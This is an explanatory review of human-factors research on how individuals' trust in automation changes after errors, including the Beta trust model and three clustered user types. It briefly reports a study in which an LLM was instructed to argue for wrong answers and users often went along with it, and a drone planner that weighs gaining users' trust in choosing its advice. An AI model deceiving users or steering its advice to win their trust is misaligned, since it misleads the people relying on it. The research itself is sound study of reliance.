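# Individual differences in how people update trust in automation after errors

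## Trust, reliance and the usual reaction to an error

People who depend on automated systems, from autopilots to chatbots, revise their trust when they notice an error, but not all in the same way. After the same wrong answer, one user trusts the system a little less, another swings from confidence to suspicion and back, and some hardly trusted it to begin with. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have measured trust trial by trial since at least 1992, mostly to describe the average user. Attempts to describe individuals are more recent. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, fitted a separate mathematical model to each of 39 people and named three types among them.

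People can trust automation too much or too little. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definitions later researchers still use, gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. At some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit the controllers offered.

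### Trust, reliance, reliability and calibration

Lee and See define trust in automation as a person's attitude that a system will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, still found no agreed definition, and other authors have used the word to mean a willingness to be vulnerable or the act of using the machine. Lee and See define trust as an attitude because time pressure, workload and self-confidence also affect what people do, and a definition that counted behaviour as trust would mix the effects of these factors with those of trust.

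Reliance is the behaviour of following a system's output without checking it, whatever the person says about trusting it. Trust and reliance often differ. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, criticise research that treats a programmer's acceptance of AI-written code as a measure of trust, and point out that many developers adopt these assistants despite distrusting their accuracy. The distinction matters when comparing experiments, because some record people's trust ratings and others record whose answer they follow.

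A system's reliability is the share of cases it gets right. Calibration is how closely a person's trust or reliance matches what the system can do.

A navigation app finds the fastest route on nine trips in ten. One driver follows it past a sign saying that the road ahead is closed. This driver trusts the app too much, which Lee and See call overtrust. Another driver got stuck behind roadworks once, has ignored the app ever since, and now sits in traffic jams it would have avoided. This driver trusts the app too little, which they call distrust. A well-calibrated driver would follow the app on ordinary trips and still read the signs. Lee and See also require resolution, which means that trust changes when reliability does. If an update made the app right on only six trips in ten, a driver whose trust barely moved would have poor resolution, even if their trust had been about right before.

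### What a single questionnaire misses

Most studies of trust in automation have measured it once, with a questionnaire at the end of the session. This measures snapshot trust. Suppose two drivers each rate their trust in the app at 60 out of 100, but one has risen from 30 and the other has fallen from 90 over the past fortnight. They are likely to treat the app quite differently next month because their trust dynamics differ, meaning how their trust changes from one interaction to the next. Only repeated measurement can reveal these dynamics.

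Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation*, asked how best to summarise a person's trust over a whole session. They found that the average of ratings taken during the session captured it better than the usual questionnaire afterwards. But an average doesn't show whether trust rose or fell, so the two drivers could easily have the same average.

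In their review *Trust in automation*, Hoff and Bashir (2015) examined 101 papers containing 127 studies and sorted the influences on trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general readiness to trust machines, which is usually called propensity to trust in questionnaires. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, such as driving at night in an unfamiliar town. Learned trust comes from experience with the system.

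An error affects learned trust because it is part of a person's experience with the automation. Disposition could still affect the reaction, either by setting the initial level of trust or by changing how much each error shifts it. Lee and See expected both. The distinction matters because someone who only starts with high trust will lose it as errors accumulate, while someone who interprets every error charitably may not.

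### The average reaction

Guo and Yang summarize the earlier experiments as three patterns. A person's trust at any moment depends heavily on their trust just before, failures usually change trust more than successes do, and trust stabilizes as the person gains experience with the same system.

The finding that trust depends on its previous value goes back to a 1992 experiment by John Lee and Neville Moray. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant over three days, choosing manual or automatic control for its pumps and heater, and rated their trust after every trial. Trust rose slowly for most of the experiment. The experimenters made a pump fail on trials 26 and 40, and trust fell sharply each time, though neither the fall nor the recovery happened all at once. Lee and See explain that a fault's effect is largest immediately and then fades roughly exponentially over the following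 trials, a pattern they call inertia. A person's rating after an error therefore reflects the error, their previous level of trust, and any remaining effect of earlier errors.

Failures usually change trust more than successes do. This is the best-known pattern, and recent studies have found it with quite different machines. In a construction-robot experiment, *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust was 65.3 before anyone had worked with the robot, rose to 76.5 after it delivered materials successfully, and fell to 57.0 when it failed, so one failure reduced trust by more than the success had raised it. The pattern has exceptions. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), trust changed more after whichever outcome was more informative about the system.

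Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues found that trust eventually stabilises as a person keeps using the same technology. One bad result is a large part of what a new user has seen, but only one of many results for someone who has completed a hundred trials. A laboratory session cannot show how completely trust recovers from particular failures over weeks of use.

All of this assumes that people know an error has occurred. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss reasoning questions with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which the researchers had instructed to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one. Reliance started high and fell only when people had evidence of mistakes. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the consistently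 helpful model 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they went along with the helpful model 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time.

People's average response to errors can be weak even when the errors are obvious. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool drawing ten diagrams, with one, three or five of them wrong. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a task that paid 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. Based on the error rates alone, the chance was worth about 45, 35 and 25 cents, so bids fell by 6 cents while the value fell by 20. The comparison is inexact because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their own skill as much as the tool's.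 Still, the small drop in bids looks like poor resolution in Lee and See's sense.

### Forty trials with an imperfect aid

The older experiments included only one or two failures in a long run of successes, and these might have shocked people simply because they were rare. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, therefore tested the average reaction with frequent failures.

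The 75 participants, mostly young adults, looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, spent four minutes writing down what they knew about four famous people, and then took a memory test of 40 trials. On each trial, two pictures appeared and the participant chose the one they remembered. A decision aid then recommended the left or right picture. The participant gave a final answer, learned whether it was correct, and marked their trust in the aid on a line. The researchers converted each mark to a score from 0 to 100. The aid was right in 70%, 80% or 90% of trials, depending on the group. Participants knew the aid was imperfect but did not know its accuracy.

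Participants answered before and after seeing the recommendation, so Yang and colleagues could separate three things that are usually confounded: whether the person's first answer was right, whether the aid was right, and whether the final answer was right. The table gives the average change in trust for the six combinations that occurred often enough to analyse.

| Aid's recommendation | Person's first answer | Final answer | Mean change in trust (standard deviation) |
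|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 (1.0) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | +1.9 (1.3) |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | +1.6 (1.7) |
| Wrong | Right | Right | −3.7 (4.4) |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | −5.0 (4.6) |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 (4.2) |

A failure lowered trust about three times as much as a success raised it, even in an experiment where up to 12 of the 40 recommendations were wrong, so the rarity of errors does not explain the older results.

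Some of this asymmetry would appear even in someone who treated successes and failures alike, so it may not all reflect a bias against machines that err. Someone who expects the aid to be right three times in four is more surprised by a failure than by a success. If they moved their estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new outcome, it would fall three times as far after a failure as it rose after a success. Average trust at the end of this experiment was between 57 and 82, depending on the group, so the observed ratio is not far from what surprise alone would produce. Separating surprise from any extra weight on failure requires modelling each individual, which Guo and Yang attempt with a Beta model that gives successes and failures separate weights.

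A failure may reduce trust slightly more when the person could have done the task alone. When the trial ended badly, trust fell by 5.0 points if the participant's first answer had been right and by 4.2 if it had been wrong, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .07). The difference was much clearer for correct recommendations, which raised trust by 1.9 points when they corrected a participant's wrong answer and by 1.2 when the participant had already been right.

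Participants chose between only two pictures, so a wrong aid must have agreed with participants who were wrong and disagreed with those who were right. The 5.0-point fall therefore comes from people who had given up a correct answer because of the aid, and being misled may itself lower trust. The simpler reading has some support from outside the laboratory task. Lee and See cite a study of a car navigation aid in which errors lowered trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were confident of finding their own way.

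The loss of trust also depended on whether the participant's final answer was right. When participants first answered correctly and the aid contradicted them, trust fell by 3.7 points if they kept their answer and by 5.0 if they switched to the aid's wrong one (p = .01), though the aid had made the same mistake in both cases. Yang and colleagues regard this as outcome bias, a tendency to judge advice by its outcome, and find it worrying because the outcome depended partly on the participant.

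After the fortieth trial, average trust was 56.6 in the group with the 70% reliable aid, 73.8 with the 80% aid and 81.6 with the 90% aid. Reliability had no significant effect on the size of each change in trust. People with less reliable aids ended with lower trust because their trust had fallen more often.

Propensity to trust, which the researchers measured at the start with a six-item questionnaire, also predicted final trust. Each additional point of reliability went with about 1.3 more points of final trust, and each additional point of propensity with a little under half a point. Yet propensity had no significant effect on the trial-by-trial changes in trust. This fits the idea that disposition sets the starting level of trust and has little effect on how much an error changes it, although a sample of 75 could have been too small to detect a real effect on those changes.

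### The people behind the average

Participants varied considerably around the averages in the table. Among those who gave up a right answer on the aid's advice, trust fell by an average of 5.0 points with a standard deviation of 4.6, so losses within one standard deviation of the average ranged from 0.4 to 9.6 points. Part of that spread is noise, because participants with the 90% aid saw only four failures, and a participant's figure in any one row may rest on a single trial. The spread in final trust is harder to attribute to noise. It was largest among the participants who had seen the most errors, with a standard deviation after 40 trials of 25.7 points in the 70% group, against 15.0 in the 90% group.

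Averages can also mislead by making differences between people look like a response to errors. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026; DGP stands for data-generating process) reports an experiment in which people could revise their beliefs after AI recommendations. On the task after the AI made what looked to the participant like an obvious mistake, people moved their belief in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% at other times. Much of this gap reflected differences between participants. The researchers counted advice as a mistake when it contradicted a firm belief and left it almost unchanged, and such cases are concentrated among people who rarely change their beliefs anyway. Once the analysis allowed for stable differences between participants, the round and the kind of recommendation, the gap of 11 percentage points shrank to less than one and was no longer statistically significant.

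Small differences in trust can also grow. Lee and See describe a loop in which a slightly more trusting operator switches the automation on, watches it work and comes to trust it more, while a slightly warier one takes manual control and sees too little of the automation to change their mind. They also note early studies in which some people's trust closely followed the system's capability while other people's hardly changed, so an average trust curve for such a group may not describe anyone in it.

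## A mathematical model of one person's trust

Guo and Yang built a model that predicts one person's trust instead of a group's average. It uses the system's record of successes and failures, and it describes each person with four numbers. The model can predict different levels of trust for two people who watch the same system make the same mistakes, because their four numbers can differ.

### The update rule

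The model has two running totals for each person. One, written α (alpha), stands for the person's good experience with the system, and the other, β (beta), for the bad. Predicted trust is the good share of the whole:

predicted trust = α / (α + β)

The result always lies between 0 (no trust) and 1 (complete trust). The starting values, α₀ and β₀, represent a person's attitude before seeing the system do anything. Each success then adds a fixed amount, the success weight (ws), to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount, the failure weight (wf), to β, so neither total ever decreases.

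Suppose a driver comes to a new navigation app with α₀ = 6, β₀ = 4, a success weight of 1 and a failure weight of 2. Trust starts at 6/10, or 0.60. If the app picks a slow route on the first trip, β rises to 6 and trust falls to 6/12, or 0.50. If the app picks the fastest route instead, α rises to 7 and trust rises to 7/11, or 0.64. After a bad first trip, the driver needs three good trips in a row to get back to 0.60.

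The model is named after the Beta distribution, a family of curves over the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, here α and β. Guo and Yang chose it partly because trust ratings also have a lowest and a highest value, whereas the bell curve has no limits. They treat each rating as a random draw from the distribution and use the distribution's mean as the predicted trust. *TIP* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023), which extends the model to teams, explains the randomness as the subjective part of a person's rating.

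The larger the two totals, the less the ratings should scatter. Totals of 6 and 4 give a standard deviation of about 15 points on a 100-point scale. Totals of 60 and 40 give about 5 points, with the same mean of 0.60.

Multiplying all four of the driver's numbers by ten would shrink the expected scatter but leave the predicted curve unchanged, because the factor cancels out of the fraction. The curve therefore depends on the ratios between the numbers, which determine where trust starts, how heavy the starting values are compared with the weights, and how heavy a failure is compared with a success. Someone with heavy starting values gains and loses trust slowly. Someone with a large failure weight may start out as trusting as other people but loses more trust with each error. The model can therefore represent both of the effects of disposition that Lee and See expected.

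### How the rule produces the average pattern

Earlier experiments found that trust depends on its previous value, that failures usually change it more than successes do, and that it settles with experience. The first pattern follows from the rule because each trial adds to existing totals.

The second takes a little algebra. If D stands for α + β, the two possible changes in trust are:

rise after a success = ws·β / (D·(D + ws))

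fall after a failure = wf·α / (D·(D + wf))

The rise depends on β and the fall on α because a person whose trust is 0.8 can gain at most 0.2 but lose up to 0.8. When the weights are small compared with D, a failure changes trust more than a success does if α/β is greater than ws/wf. Either a large failure weight or high trust can make this true. With equal weights, failures have the larger effect once trust passes 0.5, and if trust is high enough, they have it even when the failure weight is smaller than the success weight.

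The asymmetry that Yang and colleagues found in their memory experiment is therefore not enough to show that people give failures extra weight. The weights that Guo and Yang estimated are more direct evidence, and the failure weight was larger for most of their 39 participants.

Trust settles because D grows with every trial while the weights stay the same, so each new outcome makes up a smaller part of the total. The driver's first failure cost 10 points out of 100. After 100 trips with an app that is right 70% of the time, the totals are 76 and 64, trust is 0.54, and one more failure costs 0.8 of a point. As experience accumulates, the starting values matter less and less, and trust approaches

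long-run trust = r·ws / (r·ws + (1 − r)·wf)

where r is the system's reliability. For the driver this gives 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.6), or 0.54. Since α₀ and β₀ do not appear in the formula, two people with the same weights should eventually agree, however different their first impressions were.

### Estimating the four numbers

Researchers can't observe the four numbers, so they have to infer them from a person's trust ratings. Guo and Yang used ratings that Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues collected for their 2017 study. Participants steered four simulated drones with a joystick while looking for threats in the drones' camera images. They could see only one of these tasks at a time, so the drones' automatic threat detection was useful to them. The automatic detection was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials.

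Guo and Yang first found, for each person who had already used the system, the four numbers that made that person's ratings most probable. They then used the distribution of these numbers across people as a prior, a summary of what users are usually like. On average, α₀ was larger than β₀, so participants generally began with a favourable view of the drones.

A new person then rates their trust after each of the first few trials. Guo and Yang looked for the four numbers that maximise

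log probability of the person's ratings + log probability of the four numbers under the prior

With only a few ratings, the prior strongly influences the estimates, so an unusual person looks more typical than they are. Each new rating adds a term to the first part of the sum, so the person's own ratings gradually outweigh the prior. Between ratings, the four numbers stay fixed, and the predictions change only with the system's successes and failures.

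Guo and Yang tested this by treating each of the 39 participants in turn as the new person and the other 38 as earlier users. In the main test, the new person gave ten trust ratings at the start and then one every ten trials.

### How accurate the predictions are

The predictions missed the reported trust by 0.072 on average, or about 7 points out of 100. This is a root mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight. The error varied considerably from person to person, with a standard deviation of 0.053.

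Two older models were less accurate. Lee and Moray's time-series model, built from their 1992 pasteurisation experiment, had an error of 0.101. It calculates trust from its previous value, the task performance and whether faults occurred. Optimo, a 2015 model by Xu and Dudek, had an error of 0.139. It treats trust as a hidden quantity and infers it from the machine's performance and the person's behaviour.

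Guo and Yang give two reasons for their model's advantage. Its adjustments to trust become smaller with experience, as people's do, while both older models use a linear rule. Its predictions also always stay between 0 and 1, whereas the older models' predictions sometimes have to be cut off at those limits. But the comparison wasn't entirely even, because Guo and Yang modified the older models to use only the machine's performance record. This deprived Optimo of the behavioural information it was designed to use, such as how often the person intervened.

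Increasing the number of initial ratings from 5 to 10, 20 and 40 reduced the error only slightly, from 0.076 to 0.072, 0.071 and 0.068. The spacing of later ratings mattered more. With ten initial ratings and then one every 2, 5, 10 or 25 trials, the error was 0.059, 0.064, 0.072 or 0.085. Asking people to rate their trust occasionally during use therefore seems more valuable than a long training session. The result also means that some of the model's accuracy comes from regularly receiving the person's reported trust. Guo and Yang did not compare the model with the simplest forecast, that trust will stay where the person last reported it, which would have been useful.

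Accuracy also depends on the task. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) applied the same four-number model to advice that is harder to mark as right or wrong. The 45 participants guided a simulated soldier through 100 houses, some of which contained a threat. Before each house, a drone recommended either going straight in, which was quick but took away health points if there was a threat, or sending in an armoured robot first, which took about ten seconds. The researchers counted a recommendation as a success if following it gave a better immediate result than doing the opposite.

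The prediction error was 0.127, well above the earlier study's 0.072, even though the model had 20 initial ratings and a new one after every fifth house. The definition of success may partly explain the higher error. If the armoured robot found an empty house, the recommendation to send it counted as a failure, but a participant may still have thought it sensible.

### A worked example with three types of people

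Chung and Yang later fitted the model to their own participants and published average values for three types of people. They distinguished the types mainly by how high people's trust was and how well the model predicted it. Bayesian decision makers reported fairly high trust, close to the model's predictions. Disbelievers reported low trust throughout. Oscillators' trust swung so much that the model predicted it badly. The upper half of the table gives the average fitted values, and the lower half gives the trust the model predicts from them for a system that is right 70% of the time.

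| | Bayesian decision makers | Disbelievers | Oscillators |
|---|---|---|---|
| α₀ | 231.93 | 71.78 | 3.83 |
| β₀ | 128.35 | 335.22 | 3.47 |
| Success weight | 2.21 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Failure weight | 1.88 | 6.48 | 0.07 |
| Trust at the start | 0.644 | 0.176 | 0.525 |
| Trust if the first trial is a success | 0.646 | 0.177 | 0.527 |
| Trust if the first trial is a failure | 0.640 | 0.174 | 0.520 |
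| Trust after 100 trials | 0.677 | 0.161 | 0.543 |
| Trust in the long run | 0.733 | 0.134 | 0.571 |

For the Bayesian decision makers, 70 successes add 70 × 2.21 to α and 30 failures add 30 × 1.88 to β. This brings α to 386.63 and β to 184.75, which gives trust of 0.677.

A first failure lowers their trust by 0.33 points on a 100-point scale, while a first success would raise it by 0.22. In the fitted model, they weight failures slightly less than successes, but their trust starts at 0.64 out of 1, so it has more room to fall than to rise. The ratings alone could therefore give the false impression that these people weight failures more heavily.

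Their trust also moves very slowly. The starting values add up to about 360, as much as 170 trials with this system would contribute. After 100 trials, the initial attitude still accounts for well over half of the total, and even after 1,000 trials trust would be 0.72, still a little short of its long-run value. No participant gets near that value in an hour-long session, so the bottom row shows projected trust rather than observed trust.

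A disbeliever with these values loses trust in a system that is right in 70% of trials. One failure weighs about fifteen times as much as one success, so trust falls from 0.18 towards 0.13. The system would have to be right in about 94% of trials for this person's trust to settle as high as 0.5.

These averages don't describe any actual person, because people with large starting values dominate them. For example, one person might have starting values of 4 and 1, so their trust begins at 0.80, while another has starting values of 40 and 360 and begins at 0.10. Their average trust is 0.45. But their starting values average 22 and 180.5, and a person with those values would begin at 0.11, almost the same as the second person. Averaging may also explain why the steps in the table are so small. People in the memory experiment lost around 4 points after a typical failure, more than ten times the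 loss calculated for the Bayesian decision makers. The tasks were different, but a few participants with very large starting values would be enough to make a whole group's trust seem to barely change.

The model doesn't explain why the oscillators' trust swings more than other people's. With their values, it predicts that a first failure lowers their trust by only half a point, and that their trust would fall no further than 0.27 even if the system failed 100 times in a row.

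The model treats the oscillators' swings in trust as noise. The oscillators' small starting values imply a wide Beta distribution, with an initial standard deviation of 17 points, compared with 2.5 points for the Bayesian decision makers. Ratings can vary widely within such a distribution while its mean hardly moves. Guo and colleagues also found that, for some participants whose trust oscillated, the predicted curve could not follow the ups and downs, although most of the ratings fell within the range predicted to contain 90% of them.

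This doesn't prove that oscillators' ratings are random. Someone might react strongly to the latest success or failure on every trial, including the hundredth. The Beta model can't represent this person, because its adjustments to trust get smaller as experience accumulates. Its best fit might be a nearly flat line with a lot of noise around it, even though the swings in the person's ratings closely followed the system's performance.

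### What "Bayesian" means here

The word "Bayesian" has two uses in this research. Guo and Yang use Bayesian inference to estimate a person's four numbers, so it describes how the researchers learn about that person. "Bayesian decision maker" is a label for people whose ratings are fairly high and follow the model's curve. Neither use means that a person learns as probability theory prescribes.

An ideal Bayesian observer would be more constrained. Suppose a system makes errors at a fixed but unknown rate, and someone wants the best estimate of the chance that its next answer will be right. *Brain signatures of a multiscale process of sequence learning in humans*, a neuroscience paper, gives the solution for an observer who begins with no idea of the rate:

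estimate = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

*Brain signatures of a multiscale process of sequence learning in humans* uses a formula that gives an estimated probability of success of (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.67, after seven successes and three failures. Adding the 1 and the 2 is equivalent to starting with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. An observer with a firmer initial opinion would start with more imaginary trials but would still count each real success and failure once.

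The Beta model matches this ideal only if the success weight and the failure weight are equal, in which case the long-run formula reduces to r, the true reliability. With unequal weights, trust settles at a different value, and more experience does not correct it. If an app is right 70% of the time, the trust of the driver who weights failures twice as heavily as successes settles at 0.54. With the average values for Bayesian decision makers it settles at 0.73, close to the true figure, and with those for disbelievers at 0.13.

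Whether 0.54 is a mistake depends on what the rating means. Trust is an attitude rather than a probability, and participants in the drone experiment rated the drones' reliability separately from their trust in them. Someone who would lose much more from a failure than they would gain from a success might reasonably report trust below the success rate.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, avoided this difficulty by asking 240 people directly how likely the AI was to be right on the next trial. The participants worked with a simulated AI assistant on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures, with ten trials of each. The assistant was right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time respectively. Before each task, participants also said what they would believe if the next answer turned out to be right, and what they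 would believe if it turned out to be wrong. From these replies the researchers worked out how many imaginary trials each person's initial opinion was worth. The ideal change in belief after trial t is then

ideal change = (outcome − current belief) / (imaginary trials + t)

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A person who begins at 0.60 with ten imaginary trials and sees a wrong answer should move by −0.60/11, to about 0.55. On average, people moved in the right direction but only about half as far as this formula prescribes.

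That average combines trials on which people changed their reported belief with trials on which they didn't. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju reanalysed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) and found that 67.3% of reported beliefs did not change from one trial to the next. Among those that did change, the slope relating actual changes to ideal ones was 0.95, close to the ideal value of 1. The researchers warn against reading this as proof of nearly ideal learning, because it leaves out every occasion on which people failed to react. Some people may also have changed their belief slightly without bothering to report it.

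The finding fits poorly with the Beta model, which predicts some change after every trial. A forecast of no change would be a hard baseline to beat, because in this experiment it would have been exactly right two times out of three.

Biswas and colleagues also tested how well a short series of reports can identify the rule a person follows. They compared 18 candidate rules. The rule that the belief never changes best described 233 of the 656 series, more than any other rule. Among rules that allow change, the one that most often described a series best gave different weights to successes and failures, as the Beta model does.

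The researchers then simulated ten-trial series from known rules and tested whether their method could identify the rule behind each one. It succeeded in 60% of cases for the rule of no change, 40% for the rule with different weights, and between 4% and 16% for several others. Guo and Yang have an easier task, because they estimate four numbers within a single rule instead of choosing among 18 rules. Even so, estimates from a person's first five or ten ratings probably depend a good deal on the prior.

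### Assumptions

Guo and Yang assume that the system's reliability stays constant. If reliability changes, the model adapts very slowly. Suppose the driver's app has been right on 70 of 100 trips, and then an update makes it right on only 30% of trips. After 20 more trips, predicted trust has fallen from 0.54 to 0.47, but it would eventually settle at 0.18 if the app stayed that unreliable. Real people may react faster, or may not notice the change for some time.

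The slowness arises because trust in the model depends only on the total numbers of successes and failures, so an error on the first trip affects final trust as much as an error on the hundredth. An alternative described in the neuroscience paper uses "leaky" counts, in which the influence of each observation fades exponentially as new ones arrive. Trust then keeps responding to recent events, which suits both a changing system and a person whose trust never settles. Models with a constant learning rate, which psychologists use to study how people learn from advice, behave similarly.

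The model also treats every outcome as either right or wrong. The drones in Guo and Yang's data could miss a real threat or raise a false alarm, and the model gives both errors the same weight. It also gives equal weight to errors that mislead the user and errors that the user catches, although the first kind lowered trust more in the memory experiment. Guo and colleagues graded performance instead. In their experiment, a drone that was right at seven out of ten locations added 0.7 of a success weight to α and 0.3 of a failure weight to β.

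They also extended the model to include what people hear from others, which the original leaves out. Thirty participants worked in pairs with two drones and told each other how much they trusted the one they had just used. Leaving this information out of the model raised its error from 0.057 to 0.085 for the more reliable drone and from 0.082 to 0.107 for the less reliable one. These errors come from fitting ratings already collected, so they aren't comparable with Guo and Yang's prediction errors.

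The model also requires that people learn immediately whether the system was right. A driver who never finds out that another route would have been faster has seen no failure, so the model adds nothing to β. Guo and Yang suggest that delayed results may require a different version of the model.

Guo and Yang had data from only 39 people, so they assumed that the four numbers are independent of one another. Under this assumption, knowing that a person begins with low trust does not help predict how heavily that person weighs failures. But in Chung and Yang's averages, the disbelievers have both the lowest starting trust and by far the largest failure weight, which suggests that the two are related. If they are correlated, researchers could use a prior that includes the correlation to identify such people from fewer ratings.

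## Laboratory studies that found three types of people

Guo and Yang built their model to predict trust, and they noticed the types while checking its predictions. They plotted each of their 39 participants' reported trust against the model's curve. Most people's ratings stayed close to the curve, but some strayed far from it, and four people reported almost no trust throughout. Guo and Yang then used a standard grouping procedure and found three groups: Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers. Two later experiments, with 45 and 130 people, used nearly the same procedure and also found three groups. Jessie Yang of the University of Michigan co-wrote all three studies, and the participants in each were young adults, with an average age between 22 and 25.

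### Thirty-nine people and four drones

Guo and Yang analysed ratings from the 2017 experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which people steered four simulated drones while watching for threats. Participants practised with the joystick for 30 trials, then did eight trials of both tasks together. These eight trials introduced the four possible results: the drones could detect a real threat, miss one, raise a false alarm, or correctly find nothing. The 100 trials that followed took about an hour, with a break halfway. Participants earned $10 plus a performance bonus of up to $5, so misplaced trust could cost them money.

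Guo and Yang identified the types from the trust ratings of the 39 people whose alerts were the simpler kind, with only two states, threat or no threat. Yang and colleagues had also studied more transparent automation and observed that it may reduce the "cry wolf" effect, in which people begin to reject a system after repeated false alarms.

Guo and Yang grouped all 39 people together, whether their drones were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, so some people's low trust could partly reflect less reliable drones. Drone reliability is a poor explanation for the four who reported almost no trust, because even the least reliable drones were right in 70% of trials.

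### Two scores for each person

The procedure needs each person's 100 ratings boiled down to two scores. Average log trust measures how much the person trusted the system overall. Researchers take the logarithm of every rating and average the results:

average log trust = (log t₁ + log t₂ + … + log tₙ) / n

Here each t is a trust rating between 0 and 1, and n is the number of ratings. Logarithms depend on ratios, so going from 0.01 to 0.02 changes the logarithm as much as going from 0.4 to 0.8. Differences between low ratings therefore affect the score more than equal differences between high ratings, such as 0.6 and 0.9. Guo and Yang chose the score because it separates people who almost always report zero trust from everyone else. Zero has no logarithm, so an analyst has to replace zero ratings with a small number, and the choice of number affects how far the disbelievers' scores are from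 those of the other participants.

The other score is the prediction error, which is low when a person's trust changes roughly as the Beta model predicts. The procedure needs both scores. A Bayesian decision maker and an oscillator can have similar average trust, so the procedure uses prediction error to distinguish them. The model predicts a Bayesian decision maker and a disbeliever about equally well, so the procedure distinguishes those two by average log trust.

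Three hypothetical people illustrate the scores. Each alternates between two ratings, and for simplicity the model predicts the midpoint of the two ratings on every trial.

| | Ratings | Predicted trust | Average log trust | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.75 and 0.65 | 0.70 | −0.36 | 0.05 |
| Ben | 0.03 and 0.01 | 0.02 | −4.06 | 0.01 |
| Carla | 0.90 and 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.65 | 0.30 |

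Ben stands out on log trust and Carla on prediction error. Carla's log trust is also slightly below −0.51, the score of someone who reports 0.60 every time, because the logarithm gives her low ratings more influence than her high ones. Large swings in ratings can therefore affect both scores.

The log trust scores in the table span nearly 4 units, while the prediction errors span only 0.3. Guo and Yang put the two scores on a common scale before grouping people because otherwise the groups would have depended almost entirely on log trust.

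The model's error in predicting a person's trust also depends on how often it receives a new trust rating, which differed across the three studies. In the largest study it received one after every trial, so its error for the same person would probably be smaller there than in Guo and Yang's main test. An oscillator is therefore someone whose trust is hard to predict compared with that of other people in the same experiment, rather than someone whose error exceeds a fixed cutoff.

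### From scores to groups

Each participant is now a point on a chart, with average log trust along one axis and prediction error along the other. K-means clustering divides the points into k groups, where k is a number the researcher chooses. It starts with k provisional centres and assigns each point to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its points and reassigns all the points, repeating these two steps until no point changes group. The researchers name the groups after looking at the people in them.

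Choosing k, the number of groups, takes some judgement. Adding groups reduces the distance between the points and their centres, and with 39 groups for 39 people the distance would be zero. Guo and Yang used the elbow rule. They added up the distances for different numbers of groups and looked for the point after which another group reduced the total only slightly. Suppose the total is 100 with one group, 60 with two, 25 with three, 21 with four and 18 with five. A graph of these totals drops steeply until three and then flattens, like a bent arm, so its elbow is at three. Guo and Yang's graph also had its elbow at three.

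Bhat and colleagues, who ran the second study, checked the number of groups with a silhouette score as well. This score compares a person's average distance from members of their own group (a) with their average distance from members of the nearest other group (b):

silhouette score = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

A score near 1 means the person is much closer to their own group than to any other, and a score near 0 means they are on the border between two groups. Both methods also indicated three groups in the second study. K-means would divide even an evenly spread cloud of points into three groups if set to find three, so the procedure alone cannot show whether people really come in three types.

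### What each type's ratings look like

A Bayesian decision maker's trust ratings change most near the start of a 100-trial session. Trust dips after failures and rises slightly after successes, and by the second half it stays within a narrow range. When the ratings are plotted, the model's curve runs through the middle of them. Guo and Yang observed this early change and later stability in most of their participants.

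A disbeliever's trust ratings stay low and nearly flat, hardly rising even after dozens of correct detections. The ratings are easy to predict because they change so little, so a small prediction error is not evidence that the person is learning from the system's performance.

An oscillator's trust ratings rise and fall by large amounts throughout the session, while the model's curve through them is much smoother. The procedure could also put people in this group whose trust never oscillated. For example, someone who trusted the system for 50 trials and then gave up on it for good might also have a large prediction error.

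### Searching a hundred houses

Bhat and colleagues studied how people take advice rather than how they detect threats. In their experiment, a drone recommended whether to send an armoured robot into each of 100 houses ahead of a simulated soldier. The soldier lost 5 points of health for each threat met without the robot. The researchers recruited 46 people and excluded one who failed an attention check. The remaining 45 received $20 plus a bonus of up to $10, which depended on how quickly they finished and on the soldier's final health.

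Participants knew that the drone was imperfect but not how often it was wrong. After each house, they rated their trust in its recommendations on a 100-point slider. The task took 51.5 minutes on average. In Bhat and colleagues' example, the participant's trust often rose when following the recommendation would have led to a better outcome than doing the opposite, and fell when it would have led to a worse one.

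A planning algorithm chose each of the drone's recommendations by weighing the expected loss of health, the time, and a running estimate of the participant's trust. Unlike the surveillance drones, this drone had no fixed reliability. The algorithm modeled people as following a recommendation with a probability equal to their trust and otherwise doing the opposite. It also gave some weight to gaining trust, more at the early houses than at the late ones.

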